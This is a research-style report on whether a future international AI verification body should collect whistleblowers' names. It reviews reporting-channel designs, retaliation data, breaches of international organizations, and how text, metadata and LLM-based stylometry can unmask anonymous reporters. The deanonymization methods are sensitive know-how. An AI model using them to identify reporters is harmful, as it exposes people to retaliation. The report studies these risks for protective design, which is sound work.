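# Whether an AI verification body should hold whistleblowers' identities

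## How insiders would report to an AI verification body

An AI verification body would be an international organization that checks whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence, mostly states, comply with it. The agreement could, for example, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a single model, or require developers to run specific safety tests on a model before releasing it widely. No such body exists yet. Researchers who have sketched one expect it to monitor AI chips with technical devices and also to rely on engineers, contractors and officials who see a violation from the inside and report it. Most writers call these people whistleblowers. This report calls them reporters, and never uses that word for journalists.

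Hackers and leakers have repeatedly got confidential data out of international organizations, and a list of people who informed on their own government would be valuable to that government's intelligence service. An AI verification body could avoid this risk by never collecting or keeping reporters' names. But names would help the body if it wanted to ask a reporter a second question, judge whether the reporter is believable, or pay a reward.

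### What the body would check, and who would notice a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that a state's declarations are true, meaning that a given model came from the data, code and chips the state names and has the properties the agreement requires. The second is to check that the declarations are complete, by accounting for the use of every known AI data center and making sure that nobody has built a hidden one. Both tasks cover only projects that run thousands of AI chips for months.

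The proposal has six layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and states' own intelligence work. The technical layers still need a lot of research, and until it succeeds a cheating state could probably get around them. A whistleblower program needs no new technology, so a body that states set up soon would rely heavily on it.

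An AI verification body would have many potential reporters. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, according to Baker and colleagues, and who might notice a violation depends on what it is. If a state falsely declared how it trained a model, the project's researchers and engineers could know, as could the officials who ordered the deception and the specialists who tampered with the monitoring equipment. A hidden data center would have many more witnesses, including the people who pour its concrete, guard its gate, supply its chips and electricity, and process its invoices. Some other groups of potential reporters are very small. One academic whom the team interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought that the few groups who are very good at attacking hardware all know each other. A verification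 body could hope to approach most of these researchers, but a government trying to identify a reporter would start with the same short list.

Even an employee who knows of no violation may know something that contradicts a declaration, such as how many chips a project really had. The body could therefore show staff the relevant parts of their employer's declarations and ask whether they are right. But a state that splits the work finely enough, and picks people who will lie for it, may leave nobody both able and willing to report. Baker and colleagues concede that they do not know whether any incentive would overcome this.

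### Whether any such body is on the way

As of late November 2026 states are not negotiating one. The nearest thing is an appeal. On November 23, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit itself did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* made clear, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The next dates at the UN are an informal plenary on December 15 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, both listed in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

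The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, disagree on how to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". UN talks on autonomous weapons give no reason to expect quick progress either. After 14 years of discussion, states this month extended the talks by two years without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles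 Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The newsletter Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* mentions a declaration by more than 30 countries calling for the UN to explore whether AI needs a new institution, and a proposal from OpenAI's leaders for an authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with powers to inspect and audit. The newsletter's own view is that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for software that anyone can copy. That objection is weaker against a scheme like the one above, which monitors chips, but it is a reason to use human sources, since a copied file leaves little for an inspector to find. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, report that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The proposed institutions exist only on paper,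 so how to handle reporters' names is still a design question.

### Two designs for a reporting channel

Baker and colleagues worry that the accused state could stop a report from arriving, a problem ordinary whistleblower offices rarely face. A state can watch its AI engineers on video and plant backdoors in their computers, and encryption tools such as Tor don't protect someone whose screen is being watched. They propose that the verification body secure a building near the developer's offices, and that the agreement oblige the state to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. Because all of these employees would go, a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. Visits would all last equally long, so that a long conversation doesn't give anyone away. The body would also have to check that the state sends the right people, for instance by looking at publication records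 or testing whether visitors know what their job requires. Tor or something like it might be enough for people under lighter surveillance, such as staff at a supplier with 100,000 employees.

This hides the reporter from the state but not from the body, whose staff have just confirmed the visitor's identity and are meeting them in person. The staff could choose not to record who said what, but the design does not require this, and its provision for strong internal confidentiality rules is only general.

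The other design is legal, a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The treaty would restrict dangerous AI work and create an agency to police it. Article X protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith pass on credible information about matters such as concealed chips, undeclared data centers or forbidden training runs. It also protects their families and close associates. States must prevent retaliation and offer reporters asylum or humanitarian protection, with safe-conduct papers, and non-disclosure agreements cannot be enforced against protected reports. The agency must run reporting channels that are "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous". Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection if a majority of the agency's Executive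 Council approves, and the accused country must then open the suspected site within 24 hours.

Under Article X, the agency and the states may disclose a protected name "only when strictly necessary", and unauthorized disclosure violates the treaty. This rule only makes sense if somebody holds the names. It would give states and officials a reason to keep quiet, but it would protect much less against theft, because the victims may never prove who broke in and any penalty would come after the accused government had read the file. The draft also calls for each state to run its own channel connected to the agency's, which increases the number of places where a name could be stored.

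### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reports

Three arrangements are possible between a reporter and whoever receives the report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) includes examples of each.

- **Confidential report.** The recipient knows who the reporter is and promises not to tell. Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, spoke to New York Times journalists about a secret surveillance program, and they kept his name out of the paper.
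- **Anonymous report.** The recipient cannot identify the reporter from what it holds. Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified document to the news site The Intercept in 2017 without giving her name. Her anonymity did not last long.
- **Pseudonymous report.** The report comes under a code or an alias, so the recipient can link several messages to one unnamed person. The source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak from an offshore law firm, dealt with German journalists as "John Doe". Beri and Baker class this source as anonymous, which is also true, but the alias is what allowed a conversation.

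Only the confidential arrangement puts the whistleblower's name in the recipient's files. Winner's case shows that investigators can still identify a whistleblower whose name the recipient does not have.

### What exposure costs a reporter

An employer who learns a reporter's name can fire the reporter, sue, and warn off other employers. A state can do all of that and can also imprison the reporter, confiscate a passport, or put pressure on relatives who stayed behind. Laws against retaliation work because courts can overrule the employer. When the accused is a government, the reporter would have to seek protection from that government's own courts and police, which is why Article X relies on asylum. Asylum helps only those who can still leave the country. A leak of the reporter's name can't be undone, and the accused state is likely to be good at identifying reporters. It may run a capable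 hacking service, and as a party to the agreement it may have its own nationals on the verification body's staff.

Beri and Baker tried to measure, with AI in mind, how often whistleblowers suffer once the accused knows who they are. Mauricio Baker is also the lead author of the RAND paper, so the two works are not independent. The pair drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that supports whistleblowers, and the other from Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. Where the sources left some cases unclear, Beri and Baker give a range from the lowest to the highest possible share.

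| What happened to the 30 reporters | Share |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The minimum figure of 13% for death threats represents four people, three of whom worked for private companies, so a whistleblower can receive death threats without accusing any state.

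Most of these people reported under their own names, so the accused generally knew whom to punish. That makes them a suitable group for judging the harm exposure causes. However, the sample is skewed and could either overstate or understate retaliation. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, because retaliation makes a case newsworthy. But 73% of the cases took place in the United States, where whistleblowers have some legal protection, and few resemble an engineer informing on a government determined to hide a weapons-grade AI project. Retaliation rates in that situation could be much higher, and no dataset exists to check.

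Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Winner and Chelsea Manning, later lost it. Beri and Baker think the share is low mainly because of how they built the sample, not because reporters care little about staying unnamed. Lists of notable whistleblowers favor people whom the press can name and photograph, and a person who stays unnamed is less likely to become notable. Beri and Baker also point to distress. In an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia, and people in that state may not plan their own protection well. Some reporters also go public on purpose, because retaliation against a well-known person is easier to see. The share of AI insiders who would want anonymity is therefore unknown, but probably well above 13%.

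The evidence that exposure deters other people is thinner. At least 13 of the 30, and perhaps as many as 25, feared retaliation, but all of them spoke anyway. The list includes only people who spoke, so it leaves out anyone whom fear silenced. Beri and Baker gathered some material on colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too sparse to release. It seems safe to say that insiders fear retaliation and that some stay silent because of it. Any estimate of how many more would stay silent after a verification body had lost its files would be a guess.

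### The argument for holding no names

The case against keeping reporters' names has four premises. The figures above provide evidence for the second, and later sections test the rest.

1. Bodies of this kind get breached. "What past breaches of international organizations show" checks this against the record.
2. Exposure would harm reporters gravely and deter others. The harm is well supported for reporters in general and the deterrence is plausible. "What can identify a reporter" asks a further question, whether taking the name out of the file is enough to prevent exposure.
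3. Only data that the body never held is safe from theft. "Never collecting identities compared with deleting them" weighs this against the milder policy of collecting names and erasing them soon afterwards.
4. The body can do its work without names. Three sections test this, each against one need: "Contacting a reporter again without knowing the name", "Checking whether an unnamed reporter is credible" and "Paying rewards to unnamed reporters".

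If all four hold, the verification body should hold no names.

The fourth premise matters more than its place in the list suggests. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, names are both dangerous to keep and necessary, and the body has to weigh the danger against the need case by case. The body can avoid that choice by letting a lawyer, a charity or some other outside custodian keep the name while the body keeps only the report. "Letting someone else hold the identity" examines whether that removes the risk or only moves it to the custodian.

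## What can identify a reporter

A verification body holds data that can identify a reporter even if it never asks for a name. Direct identifiers, technical traces and the content of the report all help an employer work out who made it. The employer can start from the staff list and cross off everyone who couldn't have known what the report contains, was elsewhere on the day it describes, or writes in a different style.

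### Direct identifiers, technical traces and content

Direct identifiers include a name, a phone number, a bank account and a staff badge scanned as proof of employment (see "Checking whether an unnamed reporter is credible"). The body can choose not to ask for these and can delete any that a reporter volunteers.

Technical traces are harder to avoid because machines create them automatically. A web server normally logs each visitor's network address and the time of the visit. A document file often carries its author's user name, and a photo may record where it was taken. Many color laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. A reporter can hide the network address with Tor, which passes traffic through several relays, but the server can still log when the report arrived. If the body's records show that a report came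 in at 21:42 on a Tuesday, and the employer's network logs show three employees using Tor at that minute, the candidates narrow to those three.

Reality Winner was caught mainly through her employer's logs. According to the FBI's affidavit, an internal audit found that six people had printed the classified document, and a check of their work computers showed that Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. Outside researchers also read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from the scan The Intercept published.

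A report can identify the person who made it even when it contains no names. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives the example of an invented paint company, where an employee, Jane Doe, reports that the head of the Colours and Lacquer Group poured a toxin into a sink after "our group meeting". The word "our" narrows the search to about five people. If the key-card logs show that only Doe stayed behind after the meeting, she is identified. Another version of her report names the manager, the date, the room and the chemical, but can hide her better because it leaves out her own movements.

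Software that strips out names leaves much identifying information in place. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) reports that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. Some information also identifies a reporter however they phrase it, because only a few people knew it.

### How 400 candidates become two

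Suppose the verification body receives an unsigned report about an AI developer with 400 staff. The report claims that clusters 4 and 5 ran throughout February, although the state's declaration omits them, and that the deputy director told a planning meeting on March 3 to keep it that way. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration.

| What the employer can infer | People who fit | Pool shrinks by a factor of |
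|---|---|---|
| The reporter works here | 400 | – |
| The reporter can see the cluster records | 60 | 6.7 |
| The reporter attended the March 3 meeting | 12 | 5 |
| The reporter's writing style matches | 2 | 6 |

Three ordinary details have already narrowed the pool from 400 people to two.

The employer's access logs can narrow the list further, because they show which of the sixty people with permission to open the cluster records actually did. If only one of the last two candidates looked at the February records before the report arrived, the employer will conclude that this person is the reporter. A state can also use phone locations and travel records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset.

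The table also shows how much the body could enlarge the pool by discarding details. If it rewrote the report in neutral prose and kept all the facts, the pool would go back up to 12. If it also dropped the meeting, the pool would be 60. The body couldn't enlarge the pool much further and still have a claim worth checking, because only those 60 people could have known which clusters ran. Removing the mention of the cluster records but keeping the meeting wouldn't enlarge the pool if everyone at the meeting could see those records.

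No pool of possible reporters is large enough to guarantee safety. Staufer and colleagues point out that an employer could fire a whole department of five in retaliation. A government could interrogate all 12 people who attended a meeting, or bar them from traveling.

### Naming an author from the text

The last step in the example, from 12 people to two, assumes that someone can match a report to a writing style. An employer is well placed to do this because it has a short list of suspects and an archive of their emails.

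*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar situation with news articles. The program measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary, then had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge whether an unsigned article matched a suspect's earlier work. Half of the test articles came from the suspects and half from other writers. The results were reported as F1, which combines how many of the suspects' articles the program found with how often its matches were correct. A perfect score is 1. With 500 earlier articles per suspect, the program scored 0.827 for one suspect, 0.595 for three and 0.363 for ten. With only ten earlier articles, the one-suspect score fell to 0.674, and the gains leveled off at around 300. An employer with several years of someone's email would usually have more than that. Without a list of suspects, the program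 ranked the true author first in only 7.8% of cases.

News articles may be a hard test, because editors smooth out individual habits. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an experiment with movie reviews and blog posts in which a language model, given one writing sample from each of ten authors, picked the right author about 85% of the time. The two results can't be compared directly because they use different measures, but cutting 12 suspects to two seems realistic for people who write informally.

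Changing one's writing style may not be enough, because the choice of subject can also identify a reporter. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors from the same field. It chose the true author 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Human researchers managed 11%, which is worse than guessing, so their result is a poor baseline. The model did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields. Colleagues on one AI project are more alike, which would give a reporter some protection.

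Until recently a searcher needed suspects or writing samples to identify an author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, a preprint from this month, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no suspects, writing samples or web access, and asked who wrote it. Their main test used 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On public texts, when the model gave its answer a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so a searcher would know which answers to trust.

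Machine learning researchers are the people who could report a forbidden training run, so this result is bad news for a verification body. But how well the method works depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. A guard or an electrician at a hidden data center, who has probably published nothing, has little to fear from this method, though their employer's archive could still expose them. People like the journalist Kelsey Piper are at the other extreme. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she described how Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her unpublished drafts. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), a friend got the same result on another computer.

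These abilities are also improving quickly. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out less than two months apart, and in that time the share of Reddit comments that the best model could trace to a username rose from 17% to 31%. A thief who can't identify a reporter from a stolen text today can keep the text and try again with each new model.

A model that can search the web doesn't need prior knowledge of an author to identify them. Lermen and colleagues ran such a system on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the system identified nine, and it made two wrong identifications. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these numbers are uncertain. Still, a reporter's account to a verification body would be a lot like an interview in which someone describes their work.

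Lermen and colleagues also tested how much a large candidate pool protects people. They matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, at a threshold where nine out of ten proposed matches were correct. Their system found 68% of the people when there were 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% when there were 89,000. It could use whole posting histories, and the people had once linked the two accounts publicly, so reporters who take precautions should be harder to find.

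### Rewriting reports, and what it costs

If style and stray details give reporters away, the body could rewrite each report before storing it. Staufer and colleagues built a tool for this. It first rates each word by how much it might reveal. Names and pronouns start out as high risk, misspellings and unusual words as medium, and ordinary nouns as low. The reporter can change the ratings using information the software lacks, such as how many people were in the room. The tool then deletes the risky words or replaces them with vaguer ones ("car" becomes "vehicle"), and a small language model rewrites the result in smooth, neutral prose.

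The researchers tested the tool on movie reviews by 62 people. Standard software named the right author 98.8% of the time before rewriting and 31.2% afterwards, still well above the 1.6% expected from guessing. The paper's abstract also says that rewriting preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, but that figure comes from the gentlest setting and the 31.2% from a much more aggressive one, so no single setting achieved both.

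The damage to facts is more worrying for a verification body. When the tool rewrote 127 court cases, 43% of the results cited legal article numbers that were not in the original, about 20% included new dates, and nearly 5% named people who had nothing to do with the case. It also left in almost half of the direct identifiers, mostly case numbers and names that the model had spelled slightly differently. In an excerpt from a real whistleblower's testimony about a tax investigation, the tool replaced the name of the office that had dropped the charges with the words "proper noun". A body that used this tool without checking its output could send inspectors to a site with the wrong dates.

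Newer methods hide style better. Zhang and Zhang had their program explain which features gave an author away and then rewrite the article to change those features. This cut the one-suspect score from 0.827 to 0.561, close to chance, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.762. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the F1 score of authorship software by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. But Zhang and Zhang used an automatic similarity score to check that the meaning had survived, and that score would barely change if one date were wrong. In a report about undeclared clusters, that date could be the most important detail.

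Rewriting also does not change the subject matter, so Desai and colleagues conclude that it is only a partial defense. It would not hide the March 3 meeting in the example. Blacking out the meeting would hide it, but *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) warns that visible redactions can attract attackers by showing that a document is sensitive.

### Whether investigators need the original text

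The full text of a report is identity data too. Premise 3 of the argument for holding no names is that only data the body never held is safe from theft, and a body that applied this strictly could not accept reports at all. Declining to collect names is worthwhile, since a name saves the searcher all of the work above, but intruders who copy a file of unsigned reports still get identity data. ("Never collecting identities compared with deleting them" describes such a breach, at the tip-line service P3.) Boorghani's *What Is Text Sanitization?* cites a 2022 paper by Weitzenboeck and colleagues, who concluded that text is almost impossible to anonymize completely unless someone changes it radically or deletes the original.

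Investigators have good reasons to object to deleting the original report. Its exact wording can show whether the reporter saw something or only heard about it. A sentence that seemed irrelevant may become important when a second report arrives. If the accused state says that the body invented the allegation, the body could produce the original in reply. Summaries can also contain mistakes, which nobody can correct once the original is gone.

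The strength of the objection depends on the violation. To check whether clusters 4 and 5 ran in February, inspectors need the location, the dates and perhaps the number of chips, but they don't need to know about the meeting. They can look at power records and the machines themselves, and whatever they find will be better evidence than the report. But if the alleged violation is the deputy director's order to deceive the body, the meeting is the evidence, and there may be nothing to inspect.

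For violations that leave physical evidence, the body could extract the checkable claims and destroy the original report. Someone would have to read the whole report first, preferably on a computer with no network connection. Staufer and colleagues' tool can run offline, but by default it looks words up on an outside server, which could reveal part of a report. Two staff members could write separate extracts and compare them. Ideally the reporter would approve the extract before the body destroys the original, which requires a way to contact the reporter again. A form that asks for sites, dates and quantities instead of a story could reduce this work. It would also fit the narrowly scoped programs that Baker and colleagues have in mind and leave little writing style to analyze.

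In the example, the extract would still point to 60 people, and the body might reveal its contents even without a breach. If inspectors ask only about clusters 4 and 5 in February, the state learns what the reporter said. The inspectors would do better to ask for the records of every cluster over several months.

If a report's wording is evidence, the body could keep the original offline, on paper in a safe or on a computer that never connects to a network. This would stop a hacker working from abroad if the body also deleted the copy on the server that received the report, any backups and any forwarded emails. Retyping the text would remove file properties and printer marks, but a photocopy could preserve the marks. A safe does not protect against a staff member who works for the accused government, so very few people should be able to open it. The body should also destroy each original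 once inspectors have confirmed the claim by other means or closed the case.

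## What past breaches of international organizations show

Premise 1 of the argument for holding no names is that bodies of this kind get breached. A breach here means that someone gets into data they have no right to see, even if nobody can prove that they copied it. The table lists nine breaches since 2016 and one failed attempt. Two of the organizations are not strictly intergovernmental. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss association, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a foundation that governments and the Olympic movement fund together. Both hold personal data from many countries, and some governments would like to see it.

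| Body | Year | Route in | Dwell time | What intruders reached or took | Were sources or witnesses identifiable? | How and when it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADA, one account | 2016 | Stolen password | Not public | A whistleblower's account | Yes, but her name was already public | WADA announced it on August 13, 2016 |
| WADA, athletes' database | 2016 | Probably an account for the Rio Olympics | At least 18 days | Athletes' medical exemptions | No | Hackers published the data from September 13, 2016 |
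| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 2018 | Wi-Fi attack from a parked car | None, attempt failed | Nothing reported | No | Dutch officials announced it in October 2018 |
| UN offices in Geneva and Vienna | 2019 | Known flaw in Microsoft SharePoint | July to August | Unknown, because the intruders wiped the logs | Unclear, human rights servers affected | Leaked UN document, January 2020 |
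| UN network, through its Umoja software | 2021 | Stolen password, no second login check | At least 124 days | Disputed: screenshots only, or documents too | No evidence of it | Bloomberg, September 9, 2021 |
| ICRC | 2021–22 | Flaw that the ICRC had not patched | 70 days | Data on 515,000 people | Detainees and missing people, not informants | The ICRC announced it on January 19, 2022 |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | 2023 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Possibly | The court's own statements, by October 2023 |
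| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 2024–25 | Not public | Not public | About 42,000 job application records | Job applicants, not informants | The thief offered the data for sale, January 2025 |
| ICC | 2025 | Not public | Short, by the court's account | Not public | Not public | The court announced it on June 30, 2025 |
| World Food Programme (WFP) | 2026 | Not public | Not public | Data on about 600,000 Gaza households | Aid recipients, not informants | WFP told recipients on May 31, 2026 |

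### Bodies that investigate states

The OPCW checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons, which makes it the closest of these organizations to an AI verification body. In April 2018 Dutch authorities found a rented car near its building in The Hague with a trunk full of equipment for hacking Wi-Fi networks. They escorted four Russian intelligence officers out of the country within hours, according to WHYY's *U.S. charges 7 Russian intelligence officers with hacking*. The OPCW was then investigating chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning in Britain of a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers* lists both investigations as targets. Russia had a stake in the findings and had apparently sent its own officers to break into the OPCW's network.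 Dutch and British authorities stopped them, so the case doesn't show how well the OPCW's own defenses would have held.

A US grand jury indicted seven officers of the same service, the GRU, for intrusions that ran from December 2014 until at least May 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice said the targets, which included international organizations, were of strategic interest to the Russian government. An indictment is an unproven accusation, but this one names WADA among the targets. Of the cases in the table, WADA's is the closest to what a verification body should fear.

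Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian runner, helped WADA expose widespread doping in Russian athletics as the main whistleblower for its investigating commission. In August 2016 someone stole her password to WADA's database and entered her account, as WADA (2016) announced. The database stores athletes' locations so that testers can find them, and Stepanova was hiding in the United States at the time, according to DW's *Hackers target doping whistleblower Stepanova* (2016). Her role as a whistleblower was already public, but the break-in could have revealed where she was. WADA noticed it through routine monitoring, locked the account and found that the intruder had entered no other athlete's account, which suggests that Stepanova was the target.

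WADA then assured its users that it monitored all its systems continuously. Twelve days later, intruders began copying athletes' therapeutic use exemptions, which are permissions to take an otherwise banned drug for a medical reason. They continued until September 12, and on September 13 a group calling itself Fancy Bear started publishing the files. WADA learned of the intrusion that same day, according to its own account in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach*. It responded by closing all accounts created for the Rio Olympics and switching off the "forgot password" function, which suggests how the intruders had got in. WADA missed 18 days of thefts even though it had just caught an earlier intruder and knew that others were sending its users fake login emails.

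The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offenses, and it keeps files on witnesses who may be in danger if a suspect finds them. In September 2023, some months after its judges issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, it detected an intrusion. In *Measures taken following the unprecedented cyber-attack on the ICC* (2023), the court judged that the aim was espionage, described its preparations for "any potential security risk to victims and witnesses", and promised to contact anyone whose data turned out to be compromised. Rappler reported in *War crimes tribunal says September cyberattack was spying attempt* (2023) that the court did not disclose whether the intruders had taken sensitive information.

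The court suffered a second cyberattack in late June 2025. It found and contained this one quickly, according to the International Criminal Court's *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025), but was still assessing the impact at the time of the announcement. The Independent's *International Criminal Court hit with cyber security attack* (2025) reported that the court gave no further details of the impact or the possible motive. The court has good reasons for silence, since an admission could confirm to a suspect that stolen files are genuine. But the public record therefore lacks the details that would be most useful for judging the risk to whistleblowers who report to a verification body.

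### The UN's own networks

In 2019, hackers broke into computer networks at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna through a known flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. An internal UN document, described in the Associated Press' *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*, listed 42 compromised servers and another 25 suspicious ones. Three of the compromised servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which collects testimony about abuses by governments. The hackers also got into the accounts of domain administrators, who can open every user account in their part of the network.

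The human rights office's spokesman said that the hackers had not got far and that nothing confidential was lost, but it is hard to see how the office could be sure, because the hackers had wiped the logs that would have recorded what they opened and copied. An unnamed UN official told the Associated Press that the extent of the damage was unclear, especially for personal or compromising information. The people at risk included witnesses whom human rights staff had interviewed, and staff of the UN's Syria envoy who were working on sensitive investigations. The UN had known about the intrusion since August 2019, but the public found out in January 2020, because someone leaked the document to The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that covers aid work.

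Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the leaked document, thought the intrusion was clearly espionage but not the work of the most skilled hackers. He said that top Russian, Chinese and American hackers edit the logs so that no gap remains, while these hackers deleted them. If he is right, an intrusion by a more careful team might never have been noticed.

The 2021 intrusion needed much less skill. Turton and Mehrotra (2021), in *United Nations' Computers Breached by Hackers Earlier This Year*, reported that criminals were selling dozens of usernames and passwords for various organizations, including the UN, in a batch for $1,000. The intruders probably used one of these logins for Umoja, the UN's project management software, on an account that did not require a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. They got in by April 5 and were still active on August 7.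 The UN moved Umoja to a system with stronger login checks in July, but the intruders had already moved deeper into the network, and the change did not remove them.

The UN disagrees with Resecurity, the security firm that reported the 2021 breach, about what the hackers took. Resecurity counted 53 UN accounts that the hackers had tried to compromise. UN officials told the firm that the hackers had only looked around and taken screenshots. Resecurity's chief executive said the officials stopped replying once he sent them proof of stolen data. CCDCOE's *UN data breach (2021)*, an entry in a cyber-law database run by a NATO-affiliated research center, records the UN's later position that it had detected the attack before the firm's warning. Both sides had an interest in their own account, since Resecurity sells protection against such attacks and the UN would have preferred a small incident.

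### Records of applicants, detainees and aid recipients

The largest thefts were of data about people who had asked an organization for something. The ICRC helps people find relatives they have lost through war, migration or disaster, so it keeps the names, locations and contact details of missing people, their families and detainees. In November 2021 hackers entered its servers through a flaw in a login program. A fix was available, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of fixes a year, had not installed this one in time. According to ICRC (2022), the attackers had written code that would work only on these servers. The ICRC's existing protection blocked some of their files but missed most. The organization discovered the intrusion only when it installed better detection tools, as already planned.

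Hackers accessed the data of 515,000 people from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the hackers could still read it because they disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators. Encryption would protect a list of whistleblowers' names from a thief who steals a disk. But if an investigator can open the list on a networked computer, an intruder who takes over the investigator's account can open it too.

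The ICRC presumes that the hackers copied everything, although by June 2022 it knew of no publication or sale of the data. It behaved better than most organizations in the table by telling the public one day after confirming the breach. It also limited the damage to a single group of servers by keeping its systems separate.

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, learned that its data had been stolen when someone using the name Natohub offered it for sale on a hacking forum, as The Record's *UN aviation agency ICAO confirms its recruitment database was hacked* reported in January 2025. ICAO then confirmed that the roughly 42,000 records came from job applications made between April 2016 and July 2024. They concerned 11,929 people and included names, email addresses, dates of birth and employment histories, but no passport details or uploaded documents. Some of the records were more than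 eight years old, which raises the question of why ICAO still had them.

In the most recent case, on May 14, 2026, intruders got into an online form that Palestinians in Gaza use to register for food and cash from the WFP. The exposed data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and neighborhoods, which could help an armed force find someone in a war zone. The WFP shut the form down. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the agency did not say how the attackers got in, and that it was unclear whether any of the data had leaked further. According to the digital rights group Access Now (2026), the WFP told the affected people about the breach 17 days later, over the messaging app Telegram. If a verification body took that long to warn its whistleblowers, a government could question all of them before the warning arrived.

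### Insiders and carelessness

Nobody has traced any of the breaches in the table to an insider, but insider breaches may be missing from it because they are harder to detect. A hacker has to break in and may set off an alarm, but an employee who copies a file they are allowed to open does nothing unusual. The public knows about the 2019 UN breach only because an insider gave journalists a confidential document. That leak probably served the public, but someone with the same access and a different motive could have leaked a list of witnesses.

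Governments try to place people inside international organizations. In 2022 a Russian spy posing as a Brazilian intern tried to get into the International Criminal Court (ICC), which described the attempt as almost successful, according to *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt*, a news report on the website Justice Info. An AI verification body would find this hard to prevent because it would need AI specialists, who are scarce, and many of them will have worked for the companies and governments it inspects.

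The UN has little information about how often its own staff are to blame for breaches. *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021) reviewed the defenses of UN bodies for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's independent external oversight body. It found that the UN had referred only one staff member to national authorities over a breach of information security since 2007. A single referral in about 14 years could mean that staff theft is rare, that it is common but goes unnoticed, or that managers prefer to deal with it quietly.

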